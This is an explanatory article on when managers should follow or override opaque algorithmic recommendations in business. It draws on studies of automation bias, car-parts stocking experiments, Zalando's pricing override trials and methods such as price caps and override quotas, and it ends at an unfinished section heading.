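# Acting on opaque AI recommendations in business operations: disagreement, vendor disclosure, uncertainty alerts and personal data

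## What it means to disagree with a system that cannot be inspected

Many businesses now run software that recommends how much stock to order, what price to charge, whom to lend to or which patient to see first. A person can usually accept, adjust or reject these recommendations. For example, a store manager's ordering system might recommend 40 cases of bottled water for the coming week when the manager thinks the store will need 90. The system shows no reasons for its figure, and the order is due at noon.

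The system is a black box to this manager, meaning that its users see the output but cannot see or follow how the system produced it. A recommendation is an output that proposes a decision or takes effect unless a person changes it, so an order for 40 that goes out automatically at noon counts too. An override is when the manager replaces or rejects the 40. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the system (EU law calls the developer the provider). The deployer, here the retail chain, uses the system in its own operations.

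A manager may be unable to inspect a system for several reasons. Sometimes the model is too complex. It may combine thousands of learned numbers, and reading them would explain nothing to the manager. Developers have this trouble too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the makers of general-purpose AI cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. In other cases the vendor could explain a good deal but keeps it secret for commercial reasons. Often, staff see only a score or a ranking because someone decided to leave the evidence behind it off the screen. Tony Bader, a technology executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that much of the choosing is then over before anyone clicks "approve". A deployer can redesign the screen or bargain with the vendor for more information, but neither helps much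 when the model's own makers cannot follow it.

### Following too readily, and too rarely

Whether the manager should insist on 90 depends on where that number comes from. The manager may know about a street festival on Saturday that nobody has entered in the system. This is private information, a relevant fact that the person has and the system lacks. If the manager has instead noticed water selling faster lately, the sales data already contain that, and the forecast of 40 probably reflects it.

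Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system despite evidence that it is wrong. The clearest estimate of it in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The product was fictitious and erred unusually often, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a working clinic.

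Training may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI; those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors did significantly worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

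Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, a tendency to reject a system that does better on average, often after seeing it err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the name and reported five studies. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. Most began with 15 practice cases, where they saw the true results beside their own forecasts, a statistical model's forecasts, or both. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a cash bonus. Across the studies, people who had seen the model forecast, and therefore make mistakes, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. The paper compares them to drivers who excuse their own bad detour but stop trusting a satnav that makes the same mistake.

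Those participants had no private information. The model used the same eight facts about each applicant that they saw, so rejecting it was close to a pure loss. A manager who knows about a festival does have private information. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) attribute people's under-use of AI predictions more to overconfidence in their own judgement than to a low opinion of the AI.

The same person can follow an algorithm too closely in some cases and too little in others. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that people take a weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, with the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. A manager who always splits the difference would order 65 cases in the festival week, which may be too few, and would depart from the system's forecast in ordinary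 weeks for no good reason. In an online experiment on demand forecasts for 20 products, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, although the algorithm remained a black box. Guiding them to depart from its forecast only when they had private information reduced error by 34%.

So the manager may not need to see inside the system. A list of its inputs would show whether the festival is among them. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests that the firm should also ask the manager how much to adjust the 40 for what the system lacks, instead of asking for a rival forecast. If the festival adds 30 cases, the order becomes 70, and the manager's general hunch about water does not affect it.

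### One hundred decisions

Order quantities allow compromise. Yes-or-no decisions do not, and they make the arithmetic of overriding easier to follow. Suppose that the system and the manager judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. The system is right in 85, the manager in 75, and they disagree on 20. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Where they agree they score the same, so the whole gap of ten must come from the 20 disagreements. If the system is right in x of those, then

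x − (20 − x) = 85 − 75, which gives x = 15.

Suppose a manager and a system disagree on 20 of 100 cases, and the system is right in 15 of them and the manager in 5. On the 80 cases where they agree, both are right in 70 and wrong in 10. A manager who always overrides the system therefore makes 70 + 5 = 75 correct decisions, ten fewer than the system alone.

Now let the manager have private information in 6 of the 20 disagreements and be right in 4 of those 6. The system is right in the other 2, which leaves it right in 13 of the remaining 14. Overriding only in the six gives

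70 + 4 + 13 = 87.

That beats the system alone by two correct decisions and the manager alone by twelve. This modest gain depends on leaving the other 14 recommendations in place. Even a manager who always knew whom to believe would get only 90 right, because in the other ten cases both are wrong and there is no disagreement to alert anyone to the error.

Those shared errors make agreement less reassuring than it seems. If the person and the system made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 68 cases and be right in about 94% of them. Here they agree on 80 and are right in 87.5%, only slightly better than the system's overall 85%, probably because both rely on much the same evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse what economists call correlation neglect, in which a person treats the recommendation as fresh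 evidence and counts the shared part twice. In their model, the benefit of AI advice is whatever it adds to what the person already knows, minus the loss from combining the two badly. When the overlap is large and the system is weak, the loss can exceed the gain, so even an informative recommendation can make decisions worse.

The outcome in the example depends on picking the right six, and the evidence that people can do so is discouraging. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm in bail decisions. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. The paper offers suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact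 to striking events. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) discusses work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, where intervention is most needed.

### What each mistake costs

Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad, and in business they seldom are. Let C_o be the cost of overriding a correct recommendation and C_f the cost of following a wrong one. Let q be the probability that the system is wrong, given everything the manager knows. Overriding then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_o, and following has an expected cost of q × C_f. Overriding is cheaper when

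q > C_o / (C_o + C_f).

Pauker and Kassirer devised the rule almost fifty years ago for deciding whether to treat a patient in medicine. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) gives the derivation. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derives the same kind of threshold for machine learning and points out that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate.

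Bottled water keeps for months, so a surplus costs little compared with an empty shelf on festival day. If C_o is 1 and C_f is 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the manager should override on a fairly slight suspicion. With fresh sandwiches, the costs might be reversed. The threshold would then be 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, and the manager should follow the system unless nearly certain that it is wrong. The table applies both sets of costs to the 20 disagreements and omits the ten shared errors, which cost the same under every policy.

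| Policy in the 20 disagreements | Correct out of 100 | Cost if C_o = 1 and C_f = 9 | Cost if C_o = 9 and C_f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all 20 | 85 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Override all 20 | 75 | 15 × 1 = 15 | 15 × 9 = 135 |
| Override only the 6 | 87 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 11 | 2 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 19 |

The most accurate policy is the cheapest in only one of the two columns. With the water costs, a manager who cannot tell the six cases from the fourteen does better to override every time, which yields ten fewer correct decisions than following the system but costs a third as much. With the sandwich costs, the best policy is never to override, even in the six cases where the manager is right two times in three.

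A recommended order quantity should count as wrong if the manager's figure would have served the business better, since actual demand may match neither. The cost of each kind of mistake is the difference between its result and that of the correct decision. A lender's costs therefore include the profit it forgoes by turning away a good borrower as well as the principal it loses on a bad one. Elkan warns that businesses can easily measure these two costs from different baselines.

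When nobody can put figures on the costs, Nixon and colleagues rearrange the rule and compute (1 − q)/q, where q is the estimated chance that the system is wrong. If a manager puts that chance at 20%, the result is 4, and the manager only has to judge whether following a wrong recommendation would be more than four times as bad as overriding a right one.

A wrong decision may have different consequences for a manager than for the business. A manager who runs out of water after following the system can blame its recommendation, but has no such excuse for overfilling the stockroom after overriding it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with the advice changing the personal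 consequences of a decision for the judge.

### Between following and overriding

The noon deadline makes the choice look like 40 or 90, but the manager has other moves:

- check the inputs, since a wrong stock count or a missing event may explain the 40;
- get a second opinion, preferably from someone with different evidence, because a colleague reading the same sales chart adds little;
- delay, if the supplier will take the order tomorrow;
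- escalate to someone with more information or more authority;
- take a step that is easy to reverse, such as ordering 60 now and topping up midweek.

Medical decision theory treats checking before acting as a separate option. In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, a doctor can test before treating, and treats without testing only if the probability of disease is above the point where testing and treating look equally good. The value of a check can be estimated from the worked example, where the system is wrong in a quarter of disagreements. At the water costs, a manager who cannot tell which cases those are should override every time, at an expected cost of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 per case. A phone call that settled the matter would be worth making if it cost less than that.

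Waiting can also be the best choice. Nixon and colleagues describe a patient with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms and a 6% chance of developing them. Treatment would make sense only if failing to treat were about 16 times as harmful as treating needlessly, so they recommend watchful waiting. But all these options depend on the deployer. The World Economic Forum article argues that staff need evidence, alternatives and a workable way to challenge the system, and that oversight becomes a formality if managers must defend every departure from it.

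A manager is less likely to know q than any other quantity in the rule, and cannot work it out from a vendor's headline accuracy of 85%. In the example, the system is wrong in 15% of all cases, 25% of disagreements, 67% of disagreements where the manager has private information and 7% of other disagreements. The manager could tell these figures apart only with a record of past disagreements and their outcomes, and outcomes are often missing. A manager who orders 40 cases and sells out by Friday never learns whether the store would have sold 90. A theoretical paper by De Véricourt and Gurkan, summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, shows how decision-makers in high-stakes work can stay permanently unsure whether the machine is better than they are.

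The manager would also want to know which inputs the system used, how often it errs on cases like this one, and whether any confidence figure on the screen is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases it marks as 80% likely turn out true. Vendors hold some of these facts, and deployers could collect others, starting with how their managers' interventions affect profit. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment at an American car-parts retailer in which letting people adjust the forecast inputs to the inventory algorithm raised profit by 4.92% on average and helped some products more than others.

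## Stock decisions at a car-parts retailer: changing the output or correcting the input

Human adjustments raised a car-parts retailer's profit by 4.92% in one experiment, but human intervention lost money in another from the same trade, published five years earlier by two of the same researchers. Both experiments concern merchants, the buyers who decide which parts a chain's stores carry. A car has roughly 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account of the earlier experiment. Customers need their cars and will not wait for a back order, so a missing part usually means a lost sale. But so few people want any one part that the industry sells through its stock only about once a year.

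### Rejecting the tool's removals

The retailer in Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) had a tool that flagged underperforming parts for removal from particular stores. The tool forecast demand for each part in each store from data including local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. Merchants could reject a removal, and George Mason University reports that they did so more than half the time. IESE Business School mentions a consumer electronics company whose managers overrode their system more than 80% of the time.

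The researchers randomised stores separately for each flagged part. About 15% of stores followed the tool and 85% followed the merchant, so each part appeared in both groups. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 parts, but the main analysis used only the 4,397 that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores.

Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The retailer put the cost of holding a part in stock, whether or not it sold, at 25% of the part's cost, so a part bought for $40 had to earn more than $10 to be worth stocking. Overrides still reduced profitability when the researchers recalculated with holding costs of 20% and 30%.

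For parts in their growth stage, meaning those new to the market, overrides instead raised profitability by more than 23%. The average effect across all parts was negative because the great majority were mature or declining.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the merchants did better on new parts because they had private information from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealership, which buys parts directly from manufacturers such as Bosch. The manufacturers therefore learn which parts of a new model are failing well before an independent retailer has any sales to analyse. Merchants said in interviews that they talked to suppliers about this all the time. The experiment shows that merchants did better on new parts, but it does not show why.

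### Adjusting the forecast

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied merchants who could change a demand forecast before an inventory algorithm used it to make stocking decisions. Merchants could do this for some products, while the algorithm ran without human intervention for others.

The experiment covered 17,476 products from 96 suppliers, handled by 24 merchants. Most of the changes were again removals, with each product added to about 5 stores and removed from about 21 on average. The two groups contained different products, so comparing them fairly depends on the groups being similar. They did not differ significantly at the 5% level in margin, markup, earlier stock, supplier size or share of growth products, although the difference in markup was close to significant.

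The 4.92% gain from adjustments was an average, and results varied widely. Merchants' adjustments helped most for growth products, products from large suppliers and products with a high gross margin (the previous year's unit sales multiplied by the margin per unit). *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* explains the pattern by motivation, opportunity and ability. A merchant has more reason to be careful with a product that earns a lot, and more room to improve a forecast based on little history. Large suppliers are presumably better informed.

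When the researchers ranked products by gross margin and split them into ten equal groups, adjustments clearly raised profit in the top three groups. They lowered it in the second, third and fourth groups from the bottom, and made no clear difference in the other four. The top group accounted for 62% of all gross margin. The researchers extrapolated that letting merchants adjust only the top three groups would have produced about 7% more benefit than letting them adjust everything. That rule is crude, but a retailer can apply it without predicting which individual overrides will raise profit.

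The online appendix also tests whether the merchants were adding information or merely noise. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's adjustment. The error after adjustment is ε + η, and its variance, a measure of how widely the errors scatter, is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

Any adjustment adds some scatter of its own, which is var(η). It can pay for itself only if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise forecasts that are too low, because that makes the covariance, cov(ε, η), negative. The covariance must fall below minus half of var(η), or the forecasts get worse even though the merchants know something useful. In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361.16 and the covariance was −2,064.82. The net change was

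2,361.16 − 2 × 2,064.82 = −1,768.48,

a large reduction in scatter. The average adjustment was only 0.32, so merchants were not simply pushing every forecast up or down. They moved the right ones in the right direction often enough to outweigh the noise they added.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments probably took place at the same company, though neither abstract names it. Both were run at an American car-parts chain, and two researchers worked on both. After the 2020 study, George Mason University reported that these two researchers were working with the retailer on further experiments.

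| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The tool's decision to remove a part | The forecast given to the algorithm |
| Products | Parts flagged as underperforming | 17,476 products, 3% of them in the growth stage |
| Comparison | The same part in different stores | Different products |
| Average effect of intervention on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
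| Effect on growth products | Positive | Positive |
| Where intervention did harm | Mature and declining parts | Some products with lower gross margins |

An obvious explanation is that correcting an input is safer than replacing an output. A merchant who rejects a removal discards the whole calculation, including the parts about holding costs and margins that the tool probably handles well, whereas changing the forecast replaces only the tool's estimate of demand.

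Laboratory evidence supports this. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, Flicker developed a method that takes a manager's forecast, corrects it for bias and converts it into a range of likely demand from which the firm can calculate an order. Across eight experiments, this did better than both orders chosen directly by people and algorithms working alone. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests one reason. People are inconsistent when they process data that the algorithm already has, and this inconsistency affects any complete forecast they give. Asking them only for an adjustment based on private information avoids most of this problem. In the paper's model, a perfectly consistent forecaster would do equally well with either method.

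Product mix could also explain much of the difference. The 2020 experiment included only parts that the tool had already marked as poor performers. If the 2025 experiment had included only products from the second, third and fourth tenths by gross margin, merchants would have lowered profit there too, even though they were adjusting the forecast. The two sets are not equivalent, since a flagged part could still have earned a good deal in other stores, but the average effect depends heavily on which products are included.

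The two designs also allowed different mistakes. Merchants in the 2020 experiment could only object to a removal, so a general reluctance to drop products would have pushed every override in the same direction. In the 2025 design, merchants could raise or lower forecasts, and the average adjustment of 0.32 suggests that they did both. If fear of empty shelves caused the costly overrides in 2020, it had little apparent effect on the average adjustment in 2025.

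Finally, the tools may have differed in quality, and the merchants may have changed their habits between the experiments. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a retailer moving to an AI-based forecasting system. Planners made smaller adjustments as the forecasts improved, and reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the forecasts came from AI.

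The two car-parts experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the type of intervention, the products and perhaps the tool all changed together. A retailer could separate them by randomly assigning similar products to three groups: one with no intervention, one where merchants override the final decision and one where they adjust the forecast. For now, the firmest finding is that merchants add value on new products, which both experiments found. This fits a separate study of managers who could override a car-parts retailer's stocking model, described in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. Managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably should not have, so about four in five overrides were probably mistakes. Their judgement was more valuable for new products and for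 products with volatile demand.

### When a better forecast does not pay

The 2025 experiment measured both forecast error and profit, and a change in one did not always come with a change in the other. Among established products, the average squared error was almost the same with adjustments (2.25) as without (2.26). Yet adjustments raised profit on the half of these products with high gross margins and made no significant difference to profit on the other half. Merchants had reduced the error on high-margin products by about 0.55 and increased it on low-margin products by about 0.53, though neither estimate is precise. These changes cancel out in an average that counts every product equally, but not in profit, because the high-margin products bring in most of the money.

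The direction of a forecasting error matters as well as its size. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, tested 38 forecasting methods on data from a spare-parts operator whose customers' orders count as complete only if every item is available. The more accurate methods tended to result in fewer complete orders, with a correlation of −0.555 between the rankings for accuracy and order completion. Methods that predicted some demand in months when there was none scored worse on accuracy, but they left extra stock on the shelf, which made it less likely that an order would be missing an item.

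The number of completed orders doesn't measure profit either, because the retailer has to pay for the spare stock. *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulated the total cost of supplying truck parts, including storage, rush orders and penalties for poor service. Two machine-learning methods had the same average error, 0.43, but one led to costs of 820,000 and the other to 750,000. The cheapest method, at 740,000, was an older statistical technique with an error of 0.52. Improving a forecast is also worth nothing if it doesn't change a decision, as when a store will keep one spare alternator whether the forecast is 0.6 or 0.9.

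### Blending at a fixed ratio

Merchants can have valuable information and still use it badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan and colleagues use the term "naive advice weighting" for the habit of mixing one's own estimate with the algorithm's in a constant ratio. Suppose an algorithm forecasts monthly sales of 100 for a brake part, and a merchant always takes the midpoint between that forecast and their own estimate. In an ordinary month, the merchant guesses 120, but actual demand is 100. In another month, the merchant correctly expects 180 because a supplier has warned that the manufacturer's original part is wearing out early.

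| | Algorithm | Merchant | Halfway | Actual demand | Error of algorithm alone | Error of halfway forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Month with a supplier's warning | 100 | 180 | 140 | 180 | 80 | 40 |

The merchant adjusts too much in the ordinary month, when the right adjustment is zero, and too little after the warning, when it is 80. Changing the ratio reduces one error but increases the other. A merchant who puts 90% of the weight on the personal estimate misses by 18 in the ordinary month and by 8 after the warning. With 10%, the errors are 2 and 72.

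Whether this merchant improves on the algorithm depends on how often warnings arrive. With one warning in ten months, the halfway forecasts miss by a total of 130 units, compared with 80 for the algorithm alone. With five warnings, they miss by 250, compared with 400. The totals are equal at two warnings. The same habit could therefore make forecasts worse for mature parts, where news is rare, and better for new parts, where suppliers have more news. Neither car-parts experiment tested for naive advice weighting, but it would produce the pattern that both found.

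In Balakrishnan and colleagues' online experiment, a list of the algorithm's inputs cut prediction error by 25%, and such a list takes little effort to provide. At the retailer in the 2020 experiment, it would have included car registrations, weather and sales history. A merchant reading it could see that a cold winter is no reason to override the tool, while a supplier's warning might be. General advice is less reliable here. Aloysius, one of McKinley's co-authors, recommends stepping in only for special events the system has no data on, and gives a weather event as an example. But this retailer's tool already had weather data, so a merchant who also adjusted for the weather could count it twice.

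A list of inputs would show that the tool uses sales history, but not that a part launched last month has almost none. An online experiment cannot show how merchants would respond when their targets depend on the result.

### Overrides that suit the manager

Some overrides have little to do with information. The Packer's *AI Cuts Food Waste in the Produce Aisle* summarises a May 2026 report by ReFED, a food-waste nonprofit. The report found that grocery managers frequently override accurate order recommendations. Their performance measures penalise empty shelves much more heavily than spoiled food in the back room, so they order too much.

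This can be rational for the manager. Suppose a chain loses as much from an unnecessary extra order as from an order that is too small. It would then want managers to raise the recommended order only when they think it is more than 50% likely to be too small. If a manager's performance review weighs an empty shelf five times as heavily as spoilage, the manager's threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. When the likelihood is between 17% and 50%, the manager gains by ordering more and the chain loses. A list of the system's inputs would not help, because the manager may have judged demand correctly. Having managers adjust the forecast instead of the order would not help either, since a manager who wants more stock can enter a higher number.

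Over-ordering can come from behavioural biases rather than bad incentives. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic ordering, found that store managers inflated recommended quantities, delayed recommended orders and rushed orders that the system had not recommended, and it attributed this behaviour to such biases. A chain can tell whether incentives or biases are the cause by changing the performance measure in some stores and seeing whether the extra orders stop.

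Incentives can also lead managers to reduce stock. In the study that FM magazine describes, managers made stocking decisions for company-owned and independent stores. They described the independent owners as more careful about spending cash and inclined to see the model as a sales ploy. Managers' overrides reduced stock 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, where they often left out products that would probably have sold. The researchers suggest selling on consignment, so that owners pay for a part only after a customer buys it. Penalising managers for every override would be simpler, but it would also discourage the overrides on new products that raised profitability by more than 23% in the 2020 experiment.

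## Price decisions at Zalando: telling good overrides from bad ones

To keep its managers' good price overrides and stop the bad ones, a retailer has to tell them apart before it sees the results. Zalando, one of Europe's largest online fashion retailers, tried to do this using its own demand forecast. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company randomly blocked some price overrides and let others through. Managers overrode about 7% of daily prices, which accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

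### How Zalando sets a price

Products start at full price. Once discounting begins, the process normally runs every week:

1. A model forecasts how many units of each product will sell in each country at 15 possible discount levels.
2. An optimiser chooses a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. It aims for the highest profit that meets a revenue target, within limits known as guardrails, such as a maximum discount and a maximum price change from one week to the next.
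3. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, see the resulting prices and can propose deeper discounts. They cannot raise a price, and the discount they propose is the same in every country.
4. Pricing managers approve or reject these proposals country by country, in batches of up to thousands of products. They check the overall level of discounting and do not look at individual prices.

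Category managers follow fashion closely and may notice a trend before it shows up in sales. *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024), a talk on Zalando's system, gives other examples of information missing from the system's data, such as a competitor's aggressive campaign or a football tournament. But a manager who sets the same discount everywhere ignores differences between countries. If a jacket needs 40% off to sell in Spain but only 10% in Sweden, a uniform 40% discount loses margin in Sweden. An average category contains about 39,000 products, so managers have little time to set prices by country. Managers also told the researchers that they sometimes override prices because they distrust an algorithm whose workings they cannot see.

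### The two experiments

Zalando began with a pilot that blocked only overrides it expected to do badly. It ranked overrides by the difference between the profit margin predicted at the manager's price and the margin predicted at the algorithm's price, and used the bottom half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. The pilot ran for 15 days without the category managers' knowledge. The researchers randomised groups of similar products together, so that shoppers would be less likely to switch from a product whose discount had been blocked to a similar one that was still discounted.

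The main trial covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its rank. The table shows the effect of blocking on the products that managers had tried to discount.

| Effect of blocking overrides | Pilot: low-ranked only | Main trial: all | Main trial: low-ranked half | Main trial: high-ranked half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | about +30% | +14% | +14% | +14% |
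| Sales | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | +11% (not significant) | −32% |

Blocking also made discounts vary more between countries, as expected when a system that prices each country separately replaces a single discount for all of them.

In the main trial, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of all overrides on profit runs from a fall of about 29% to a rise of about 4%, so the result does not show that overrides make no difference. A simpler analysis, which compares the two groups only during the trial, gives a fall of 30%, on the edge of statistical significance. The main analysis gives a smaller fall because it adjusts for a gap in profit between the groups before the trial, though that gap could have been due to chance.

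The evidence for keeping high-ranked overrides is stronger than the evidence for blocking low-ranked ones, which comes almost entirely from the pilot. Blocking high-ranked overrides cut profit by 32%, with an interval from 11% to 54%.

### What the 237% means

Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the absolute value of the profit that the products would have made with the overrides in place. The paper gives no euro amounts, so a rise of 237% could mean that a profit of €100 became €337, or that a loss of €100 became a profit of €137. When the researchers split the pilot's products by rank, one half would have made a profit with the overrides and the other a loss. The two partly cancel out, which leaves a small base and makes the percentage large.

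The low-ranked half of the main trial came from the same part of the ranking as the whole pilot, but blocking managers' overrides there raised profit by only 11%, which could be due to chance. One reason for the smaller gain may be that managers had proposed much deeper discounts in the pilot, where blocking them raised prices by about 30%, compared with 14% in the main trial. The countries and weeks also differed. A company that copied the filter would probably not triple its profit on low-ranked products.

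Both trials were also short for a business that sells seasonal goods. Category managers often discount products to clear excess stock. When the pilot blocked those discounts, sales fell by 65%, leaving many more products in the warehouse. Two weeks of daily profit figures include the margin lost to a discount, but not the later loss from selling leftover stock, such as winter boots in spring, at a much larger discount. A longer trial might show that some low-ranked overrides were worth making.

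### A filter that relies on the disputed forecast

Suppose a pair of boots costs Zalando €50 and has a full price of €100. The algorithm recommends 20% off, and forecast sales at that price are 100 pairs at a margin of €30 each, or €3,000 in total. The manager wants 40% off, and forecast sales at that price are 180 pairs at a margin of €10 each, or €1,800. The manager's price is forecast to earn €1,200 less, so the override ranks low.

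But the manager has heard from suppliers that the style is going out of fashion. In fact only 30 pairs would sell at 20% off, for €900, and 120 would sell at 40% off, for €1,200. The override would have earned an extra €300, but the filter would have blocked it because the filter relies on the same wrong forecast that the manager disagreed with.

The forecast may be least reliable for the kind of price managers propose. Gouttes explains that Zalando never discounts its best-sellers heavily but gives slow sellers very large discounts. To predict sales of a best-seller at 50% off, a model has to extrapolate, perhaps from slow sellers alone. Checking the model against past sales would not reveal the problem, because those sales include no heavily discounted best-sellers either.

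Huelden and colleagues suggest that a filter based on the algorithm's forecast can favour a manager's price over the algorithm's because guardrails limit which prices the algorithm can choose. For example, the forecast might favour 50% off when a guardrail limits the algorithm to 30%, so a manager who proposes 50% is making a change that the forecast supports. If this explanation is right, the filter mostly finds cases where the manager and the forecast agree but a guardrail blocks the change. The experiments did not test this directly. Zalando might capture some of the profit from these overrides by loosening its guardrails, but it set them because forecasts for large price changes are uncertain, and an expert who independently wants the same change provides some reassurance. The filter would still miss cases where the manager is right and the forecast is wrong.

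### Setting a limit in advance

A manager can also set a limit on the algorithm's price before seeing it. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives the example of a petrol station where the software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager sees that the station around the corner charges $4.80 and caps the price at $5.00. The manager's station charges the lower of the recommendation and the cap.

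The cap matters only when the recommendation exceeds it. If the best price is $4.95, the cap reduces the error from 15 cents to 5. If the best price is $5.10, the cap creates a 10-cent error.

With enough good data, a fixed cap usually stops being useful, because the algorithm improves and the cap does not. Suppose the algorithm estimates the best price x* by averaging n independent observations, each with standard deviation σ. Chen and colleagues show that a cap X_h is sure to reduce the average squared error if

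E[(X_h − x*)² | X_h ≤ x*] ≤ σ²/(2n).

When the cap is too low, its average squared error must be at most half the algorithm's. If σ is 20 cents, a cap that is too low can typically miss by at most about 1.4 cents when the algorithm has 100 observations and 0.14 cents when it has 10,000, and few station managers are that precise.

More data does not help, however, when the algorithm has the wrong model of demand, its data contains errors, or it lacks competitors' prices. For example, suppose two stations each face demand of 12 − 2p + p′, where p is the station's own price and p′ is the other's. Ignoring costs, the competitive price is $4. If the two stations' prices have always moved together, software that has only its own station's prices will estimate that raising them loses few customers, and will recommend $6. Charging $6 against a competitor's $4 brings in $24, while matching the competitor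 brings in $32. In Rotman Insights Hub's *'Don't fire the humans.' Why people are still needed through AI's boom*, Chen recommends using the AI's price in this situation when it is below the market price, and the market price otherwise.

These are mathematical results for simple models that use linear regression in place of the pricing software. They suggest that a manager who sets a cap should be able to name the defect it corrects. A good reason would be that the software lacks data on a nearby station's prices, rather than that $5.10 feels high.

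### Rationing overrides

A firm can also limit the number of overrides and let staff choose where to use them. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* with 553 workers at a Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines. Some workers could not override the restocking algorithm, some could override it freely, and the rest could make at most two downward overrides per machine.

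Letting workers override freely cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Under the limit, inventory fell by 1.28% and sales did not fall, because workers chose better products to override. The benefits were greatest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had stronger incentives, and for growth-stage products, on which the car-parts merchants also did best.

Unlike Zalando's filter, rationing overrides does not require the firm to predict which ones are good. A manager with two overrides could use one on the boots, whatever the forecast. But a manager with five good reasons to intervene could act on only two.

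How a manager should spend a ration depends on what the opportunities are worth. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a person with k overrides left and τ periods to go. If V is the most that the person can expect to achieve from a given position, the person should override now only if the gain is at least

V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is what the override would be worth if saved.

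Suppose a manager can override once in two days, and each day there is a 50% chance that an override would help. If a helpful override always gains €100, saving it for the second day is worth €50 on average, so the manager should use it on the first day if it would help. Suppose instead that nine in ten helpful overrides gain €20 and one in ten gains €1,000. Saving the override is then worth 0.5 × (0.9 × €20 + 0.1 × €1,000) = €59 on average, so the manager should pass up a €20 gain on the first day. Multiplying all these amounts by ten would not change either decision. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, in their model, how often someone should override depends on how unequal the gains are, not on how large they are.

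A firm whose best overrides are rare and very valuable should therefore let managers save unused overrides for later. A quota of two per week that expires on Friday would encourage managers to use overrides for small gains.

### Overrides as training data

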